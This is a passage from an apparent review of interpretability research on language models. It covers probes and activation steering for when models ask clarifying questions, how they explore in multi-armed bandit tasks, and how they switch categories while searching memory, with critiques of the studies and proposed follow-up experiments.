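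The image and question are the same on both sides of this subtraction, so any signal of their ambiguity should mostly cancel. The vector is an action direction, like the one Gong and colleagues built from pairs of verbs. It points from committing to an answer toward asking a question, and does not indicate whether asking is appropriate.

Riedler and colleagues added the vector at layers 20 to 24. In another condition, they changed only the prompt, adding the instruction "If the question is ambiguous, ask a clarifying question instead of answering." On ambiguous questions, Qwen3-VL-8B asked for clarification at the following rates:

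| | No instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | almost 0 | 0.44 |
| With steering | 0.03 | 0.92 |

Steering alone stayed below 0.20 in the other two models as well, and combining it with the instruction always produced the highest rate.

Riedler and colleagues conclude that steering reinforces a behaviour that the instruction elicits. On this reading, the model asks about ambiguous questions because of the instruction, and steering makes it follow the instruction more readily. The contrast between 0.03 and 0.92 seems to support this, but a simpler explanation also fits. Steering may push the model towards asking by the same amount in both conditions, and that push may be too small to matter when the model is otherwise very unlikely to ask.

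We can check this with log-odds, which are a natural scale for adding up influences on a yes-or-no choice. With the instruction, steering changed the log-odds of asking by

log(0.92/0.08) − log(0.44/0.56) = 2.44 − (−0.24) = 2.68

If the unprompted model would ask on 0.2% of questions, adding the same 2.68 would raise the rate to the 3% that the researchers observed. A rate of 0.2% is less than one question in a test set of 300, so it would look like zero. The instruction and the vector may therefore contribute separately to the decision, without one amplifying the other.

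The comparison is approximate because the researchers tuned the steering strength separately for each condition. For Qwen3-VL, they scaled the vector at each layer by 0.2 without the instruction and by 0.3 with it. Differences in strength don't explain the overall pattern, because InternVL3.5 had the same strength in both conditions and Molmo2 had a weaker edit with the instruction. Measuring the rate of asking at several matched strengths would show whether steering adds the same amount to the log-odds of asking with and without the instruction.

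### More asking without better judgement

Steering did not raise asking mainly on ambiguous questions, which suggests that it did not strengthen a policy of asking about them. Riedler and colleagues also report overall accuracy on 300 ambiguous and 300 clear questions, where the correct behaviour is to ask about the ambiguous ones and answer the clear ones. With the instruction alone, Qwen3-VL behaved correctly on 63.0% of all questions. It asked about 44% of the ambiguous questions, so it must have asked about roughly 18% of the clear ones.

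Adding steering to the instruction lowered accuracy to 51.3%. This implies that the model asked on between 78 and 89% of the clear questions, depending on how many of its responses were too repetitive to count. With the instruction alone, the model's rate of asking was about 26 points higher on ambiguous questions than on clear ones, and adding steering reduced this gap to at most 14 points. Steering changed the model's willingness to ask much more than it improved its choice of when to ask. The result was similar when Llama-3.1-8B was steered with an action vector for questions to the user. It asked more questions but recovered fewer of the missing details.

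To make the models ask questions more selectively, Riedler and colleagues trained a linear probe on Qwen3-VL's activations to detect ambiguity. They then added the vector when the probe predicted ambiguity and subtracted it otherwise. Accuracy on ClearVQA rose to 73–75% for all three models. It rose to 87–96% when the true labels replaced the probe's predictions, which means that the probe caused much of the remaining error.

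Among these studies, the probe provides the best evidence for an ambiguity signal that goes beyond wording. It was right on 77.2% of the ClearVQA questions, compared with 59.2% for a classifier that saw only the words. Probes on Molmo2 and InternVL3.5 did about as well, at 78%, whereas classifiers built on four older image-and-text models reached at most 66.3%. However, as in the retrieval systems, a program triggers the action based on the signal.

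ClearVQA's design suggests a good test of whether the model makes that connection itself. Researchers could ask "What color is her hair?" about two images that are as similar as possible, one with a single woman and one with two, and use the instruction to ask when a question is ambiguous. Qwen3-VL already asks more often about ambiguous questions under that instruction, so there is a natural difference to explain. The experiment would have three steps:

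1. Find the direction that separates the two kinds of image when the prompt contains no instruction to ask.
2. With the instruction present, run the installation and removal tests on this direction, exchanging its values between the two images and counting the clarifying questions.
3. Make an edit of the same size along a direction that reflects the number of some irrelevant object, such as chairs.

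If only the copied ambiguity value changes how often the model asks a clarifying question, the model's decision to ask responds to the ambiguity signal within that signal's natural range. The user's question is identical in every run, so its length and wording could not explain the result.

### From single questions to conversations

In a conversation, a request can start out incomplete and become answerable as the user adds details. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes trained on single questions could detect that change. They built 423 conversations in which the user describes a mathematics problem, a small program or a sentence to write, giving one requirement per message. The model has to respond at 1,661 points across these conversations. A point counts as underspecified if the user has not yet given all the essential requirements.

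The researchers first tested how well probes transfer between datasets of single questions, using six models. Probes trained to detect missing information in one set of mathematics problems also detected it in another, with AUCs of 0.77 to 0.97. Probes trained to detect when a passage lacks the answer also transferred between two datasets, with AUCs of 0.77 to 0.90. But probes trained on questions that nobody can answer, such as whether we invented or discovered mathematics, performed close to chance on one of the mathematics sets. The researchers couldn't determine whether this poor transfer reflects a separate internal signal, because the result changed with the layer and with controls for wording.

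The researchers tested the probes on conversations in four of the six models. In the middle and late layers, where the single-question probes normally work best, the AUC fell to between 0.20 and 0.55 in three of the four models. An AUC below 0.5 means that the probe tends to rank complete requests as more underspecified than incomplete ones. The AUC was higher in the first one or two layers, at 0.77 to 0.85, but the researchers attribute part of that to surface features of the text. In 74 to 98% of conversations, the probes indicated one or two messages too early that the user had given enough information.

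New probes trained on the conversations themselves reached AUCs of about 0.93. A score based only on how far through the conversation a message came did just as well, because later messages are more likely to complete a request. The probes' high AUCs may therefore be weak evidence of an internal signal. However, a model couldn't compute the position score during a conversation, because it depends on the conversation's total length.

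Comparing only messages at the same position removes part of this advantage. The probes then averaged 0.79 to 0.81, and a bag-of-words classifier, which uses the words in the user's messages but not their order, reached 0.79. The probes' success therefore gives no evidence that the models have worked out anything about the request beyond what those words reveal. The models may still track completeness, since the words can show, for example, whether the user has stated a price.

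### When better-timed questions don't produce better answers

Kamiński and colleagues then used the conversation probes to decide when to tell the model to ask a clarifying question. Before each response, a program converted the probe's output into a probability that the request was underspecified. If the probability was at least 0.5, the program added an instruction to ask one question about the most important missing requirement. A simulated user replied with the hidden requirement that answered the question, or said there were no further details.

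In one conversation, the user wants to know how much a muffin sale will raise and starts by saying that there are six trays. The gate gives a probability of 0.995, so the model asks how many muffins are on each tray. The user replies 12. The probability is now 0.793, and the model asks for the price, which is $2. The probability then drops to 0.345, although the user hasn't yet mentioned that a quarter of the muffins are for donation, so the model multiplies 72 muffins by $2 and answers $144. The user then mentions the donation, and the model corrects its answer to $108.

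The table gives the share of conversations that ended with a correct result.

| Method | Qwen3.5-9B | Granite 4.1 8B | Gemma 4 12B | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary generation | 76.4% | 59.8% | 50.6% | 81.1% |
| Ask at random points | 51.0% | 53.7% | 30.0% | 58.4% |
| Probe gate | 69.3% | 68.1% | 58.4% | 85.3% |
| Gate with the true labels | 72.1% | 68.1% | 66.0% | 86.1% |
| Ask until every requirement is known | 82.0% | 71.9% | 75.4% | 91.5% |
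| Restate the user's messages before answering | 83.7% | 82.5% | 63.1% | 85.6% |

Between 74 and 88% of the points where the probe gate triggered a question were underspecified, and the gate did much better than asking equally often at random. But compared with ordinary generation, it significantly improved results only for Granite and Gemma. It made Qwen's results worse and made no clear difference for Ministral.

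Better detection would not have helped much. A gate that used the true labels gained at most 8 points over the probe, and for Qwen it still did worse than ordinary generation. Kamiński and colleagues conclude that most of the remaining problem lies in how models use the clarification they receive. The last row supports this. Restating everything the user had written raised Granite's success from 59.8% to 82.5% without adding information, so models evidently have trouble combining details from several messages.

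Poor questions are also part of the problem. In 62 to 77% of the gated conversations, the model asked at least one question that had no answer in the hidden requirements. A model can correctly detect that something is missing but ask about the wrong thing, and so get no useful reply.

Clarifying questions also have little chance to help in this benchmark, because the simulated user states the remaining requirements whether or not the model asks for them. With ordinary generation, the models answered too early in at least 92% of conversations, but they could correct themselves once the missing details arrived. Real users may accept the first answer and leave. Scoring the first answer would penalise the $144 answer in the muffin conversation and show the benefit of a well-timed question much more clearly.

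To measure separately how well a model uses replies, researchers could give it the same requirements either all in one message or as replies to its own questions. If it solved 85% of the problems in the first case and 70% in the second, the 15-point drop would be due to gathering the information through conversation, and not to detection.

Here too, a program determines when to ask a clarifying question. Kamiński and colleagues ran no steering experiment, and they describe their probe results as evidence about what a probe can decode, not about causes.

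## Steering exploration in bandit and memory-search tasks

In a *multi-armed bandit*, a standard problem in statistics and psychology, a player repeatedly chooses between options, or arms. Each arm gives a random reward that varies around an average the player doesn't know, and the player sees only the reward from the chosen arm. Every choice therefore both earns a reward and gathers information, whereas a search or clarifying question is usually a separate step before the answer.

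Suppose payoffs have a standard deviation of 10 points. The player has tried arm A 16 times, for an average of 100, and arm B once, for 96. The uncertainty in an average of n payoffs is 10/√n, which is 2.5 points for A and 10 for B. A is the better choice if one turn remains, but if fifty remain, B is worth another try, because the player can keep choosing B if it turns out better and loses only a few points if it doesn't.

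### Directed and random exploration

Trying B because it is less known is *directed exploration*. *Random exploration* makes choices noisier without favouring the less-known arm. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, use a formula that includes both:

P(arm k) ∝ exp{β[Q(k) + φS(k)]}

Q is the estimated average and S is its uncertainty. A higher φ increases directed exploration by giving less-known arms a larger bonus. A lower β increases random exploration by making choices follow the scores less closely. In the example, A scores 100 and B scores 96 when φ is 0, but A scores 102.5 and B scores 106 when φ is 1.

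Zhang, Wang and colleagues fitted this formula, with an added term for repeating the last choice, to the choices of people and several commercial models. In the two-armed task, models that answered without writing out their reasoning chose more randomly than people and showed less directed exploration. Reasoning generally raised φ, sometimes above the human level. In a four-armed task where average rewards drifted over time, φ stayed negative for Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 even when they reasoned, so these models tended to avoid uncertain arms.

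### Building a vector from the entropy of choices

Rahn, D'Oro and Bellemare (2024), in *Controlling Large Language Model Agents with Entropic Activation Steering*, made an early attempt to change how a model explores by steering its internal activations. Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, chose between two buttons that gave random numbers of points. They prompted it to explore until it was fully confident which button was better. On each turn, the model wrote a short thought and then named a button.

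The model usually settled on one button after a few presses, even when both had an average of 100. In one such run, it wrote that it was keeping an eye on the other button but never pressed it again. To counter this, Rahn and colleagues developed Entropic Activation Steering (EAST), which works as follows:

1. They recorded 65 runs of up to 50 turns with equal averages. On each turn they sampled 25 responses and calculated the entropy of the choices, h, which here ranges from 0 if every response names the same button to about 0.69 if the responses split evenly.
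2. They took the activation z at the last token of each prompt, before the model wrote its thought, and subtracted the run's average activation, z̄.
3. They averaged these differences over all turns and runs, weighting each by its entropy: u = Σ h(z − z̄) / Σ h.
4. In new runs, they added αu to the activation at every token the model generated. They mostly used α = 2 at layer 16, in the middle of the network, where steering worked best.

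The formula has a useful consequence. Within a run, the differences z − z̄ add up to zero, so subtracting the run's average entropy, h̄, from every h leaves the numerator unchanged:

u = Σ (h − h̄)(z − z̄) / Σ h

The vector u therefore points from turns with low entropy for their run towards turns with high entropy. It is also fairly short, because the weights h/Σh add up to 1, which makes u an average of differences from real runs that can't be longer than the largest of them. An edit of 2u is small compared with the edits that Esakkiraja and colleagues needed to flip most tool calls. However, u comes from the last token of the prompt, and the edit is applied at every token of the response.

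### Effects on choices and written thoughts

Rahn and colleagues tested the vector on 100 prompts from games in which the two averages differed by 2 or 10 points. Their graphs show that the entropy of the choices rose substantially with α. In full games, the steered model was much less likely to settle on one button early.

Raising the sampling temperature, which makes each token more random, hardly changed the entropy of the choices, even at settings where many responses became unusable. The model could word its thought in many ways and still name the same button. To examine this, Rahn and colleagues generated 20 continuations after each token of a response. On turn 4 of one run, the choice became settled as the model wrote its thought, but by turn 17 the thought no longer affected the choice.

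They also ran a control and two transfer tests:

- A vector with the same entries in shuffled order did not change the entropy, so general disturbance doesn't explain the effect.
- They replaced the buttons with slot machines. A vector from either version of the game raised entropy in both.
- They repeated the method on another open model, DBRX, with similar results.

Steering also changed the model's written thoughts. After a high payoff from Button 2, the unsteered model wrote that the result justified its confidence and pressed Button 2 again. From the same prompt, the steered model wrote that both buttons varied a lot and pressed Button 1 to decide whether to explore further. Across 30 runs per condition, words such as "reaffirms", "superior" and "maximize" were relatively common without steering, while "variance", "volatility" and "uncertainty" were relatively common with it. Rahn and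 colleagues conclude that the model has and uses an explicit representation of uncertainty about its decisions.

### What the entropy leaves open

The entropy of the choices doesn't show which button the model presses more often. Suppose the unsteered model presses the familiar button in 90% of its responses, for an entropy of 0.33. Steering that makes the choice more random might lower that share to 70%, while steering that makes the model seek out the less-known button might lower it to 30%, but the entropy would rise to 0.61 in both cases. A model that always pressed the less-known button would have an entropy of 0, even though this is the strongest possible directed exploration.

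Rahn and colleagues did not test whether steering makes the model favour the less-tried button, so their results can't distinguish directed from random exploration, though their logged choices might. Over 50 turns, a model that always chose the less-tried button would press each exactly 25 times, while one choosing at random between equal buttons would press each about 25 times, with a standard deviation of 3.5.

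Random exploration can still reflect uncertainty. A player who knows little about either arm may choose almost at random and become more consistent as evidence accumulates. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also use a choice model that allows for this by dividing the difference between the arms' estimated averages by their total uncertainty. EAST might therefore raise the language model's uncertainty about both arms, or it might add noise to the choice without changing its estimates of them.

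Alternatively, the vector may partly encode the stage of the game. Entropy fell quickly within each run, so u largely points from late turns to early ones. Early prompts are shorter and contain no long record of pressing one button. Steering could make the model behave as it does at the start of a game, when it tries both buttons. The shuffled vector doesn't test this, but a vector fitted to the turn number alone would. Okcu and colleagues made a similar comparison in their grid world. A readout of the activations predicted how decisive the model was with a rank correlation of 0.771, but a baseline using only length reached 0.644.

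The entropy of the choices also differs from the uncertainty left by the evidence. If the model presses a button twice and then abandons it, the entropy may be close to 0, but the estimate of that button's average is still uncertain by about 7 points (10/√2). At best, the vector tracks how undecided the model is between the buttons. Asking the steered model for the probability that Button 2 is better would help show whether its estimates change with its choices.

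The written thoughts are the best evidence that the vector does more than randomise the final choice, since noise alone would probably not make the model write about variance. But such thoughts do not reliably show how a model explores. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) had five frontier models choose batches of simulated experiments. The models invoked exploration in their reasoning in 92% of cases, yet their choices clustered around candidates they had already seen and avoided uncertain ones. The strength of a model's stated intention to explore did not correlate with two of three measures of actual exploration, and correlated only weakly with the third.

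### Separating the two kinds of exploration

In an ordinary bandit game, the less-tried arm is often the one with the lower average, because the player has been avoiding it. Both kinds of exploration then make the player choose it more often. The *Horizon Task* avoids this by fixing the player's first four choices, which show either two payoffs from each arm, or one from one arm and three from the other. The player then makes one free choice or six. *Random Exploration is Random* (Luo, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from 1,392 people who had played the task.

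When people had six free choices instead of one, their first choice favoured the less-known arm more and was also noisier, so they used both directed and random exploration. Neural networks predicted 81.1% of first choices when people had one free choice and 73.1% when they had six. More flexible models did not close that gap, which suggests that much of the added noise really is random.

In *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex* (Zajkowski, Kossut and Wilson, 2017), inhibiting a region at the front of people's brains with magnetic stimulation reduced directed exploration but left random exploration intact.

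Researchers could run the same task on a model with and without the EAST vector. The table gives the choice formula's predictions for invented values of β and φ. The average payoffs differ by 5 points, and payoffs have a standard deviation of 10.

| | Equal information: chooses the lower average | Unequal: chooses the less-known arm when its average is lower | Unequal: chooses the less-known arm when its average is higher |
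|---|---|---|---|
| No steering (β = 0.4, φ = 0) | 12% | 12% | 88% |
| More random (β = 0.1, φ = 0) | 38% | 38% | 62% |
| More directed (β = 0.4, φ = 2) | 12% | 80% | over 99% |

The last column separates random from directed exploration most clearly, because randomness lowers the figure and directed exploration raises it. *CogBench* (2024), a set of psychology experiments for language models, counts any choice of the less-known arm as directed exploration. This rule works only if the less-known arm has the higher average about as often as the lower one. Otherwise, as the middle column shows, extra randomness can look like directed exploration.

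Researchers could also derive a steering vector from the model's uncertainty about each option instead of from its choices. Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025), in *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, came close to this with a game in which players combine elements to discover new ones. They defined an element's uncertainty by how rarely the player had used it, and found a sparse-autoencoder latent in layer 2 of Llama 3.1 70B that correlated with it at 0.73. When they set this latent to zero, most of the model's moves became invalid, so they could not measure its effect on exploration.

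### Switching categories while searching memory

A model can also explore its own knowledge. When people list as many animals as they can, they tend to name several of one kind, such as farm animals, and then switch to another. Psychologists compare this to foraging, in which an animal feeds in one patch until food runs low and then looks for another. Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026), in *Signatures of Semantic Search in the Activations of Large Language Models*, studied these switches in five open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

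Four of the models were also examined with the Jacobian lens, which translates middle-layer activations into words the model is disposed to produce. The fewer unnamed animals from the current category there were among the 25 most active words, the more likely the model was to switch categories. In three of the four models, this count predicted switching better than the number of unnamed animals left in the whole category, at least in the layers where the effect was strongest. Switching therefore seems to depend on which animals are readily available to the model, not just on how many remain.

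To find a general direction for switching, Leckie and colleagues trained a classifier on activations just before each new animal, using 100 lists per model. In Gemma-2-9B, it predicted switches in held-out categories with an AUC of up to 0.72. They then added or subtracted the direction while the model wrote new lists. At layer 26, adding it raised the share of switches from 29% to 70%, and subtracting it lowered the share to 7%. Random directions of the same size, perpendicular to the fitted one, gave 29% and 32%.

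The results were less clear elsewhere, because switching rose whether the direction was added or subtracted. At layer 20 of the same model, adding it raised switching to 75% and subtracting it raised switching to 62%. At layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, where the normal rate was 32%, adding the direction gave 76%, subtracting it gave 51%, and random directions gave 61% and 56%. Two animals picked at random will often belong to different categories, so, as in the earlier problem of random exploration, an edit that merely disrupts the order of the list can look like exploration.

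Disruption is a less natural explanation for the fall to 7%, but the fall doesn't show that the model searched one category more thoroughly. In the published example, the steered model stayed mostly with farm animals and soon repeated cows, pigs and goats several times. The edits in Gemma were also large, at half the typical length of the residual stream vector, compared with at most 6% in Kumaran, Daw and colleagues' abstention experiment.

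The switching direction, like the action-derived vectors for tool calls, is derived from what the model did next, so it may not represent uncertainty. But activations moved along it as the model approached a switch, so it could plausibly link running out of readily available items to looking elsewhere. Leckie and colleagues suggest that similar signals might control web searches, though their models had no search tool.

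A version of the task with a search tool could ask the model to list members of a small category, such as venomous mammals, and let it either continue from memory or search. Researchers would measure the activation's position along the switching direction just before a natural switch, then set it to the same position earlier in the list. If the model then searched more often, the direction would influence external search at values that occur naturally. If the model only jumped to other animals, the direction would be specific to moving around in memory.
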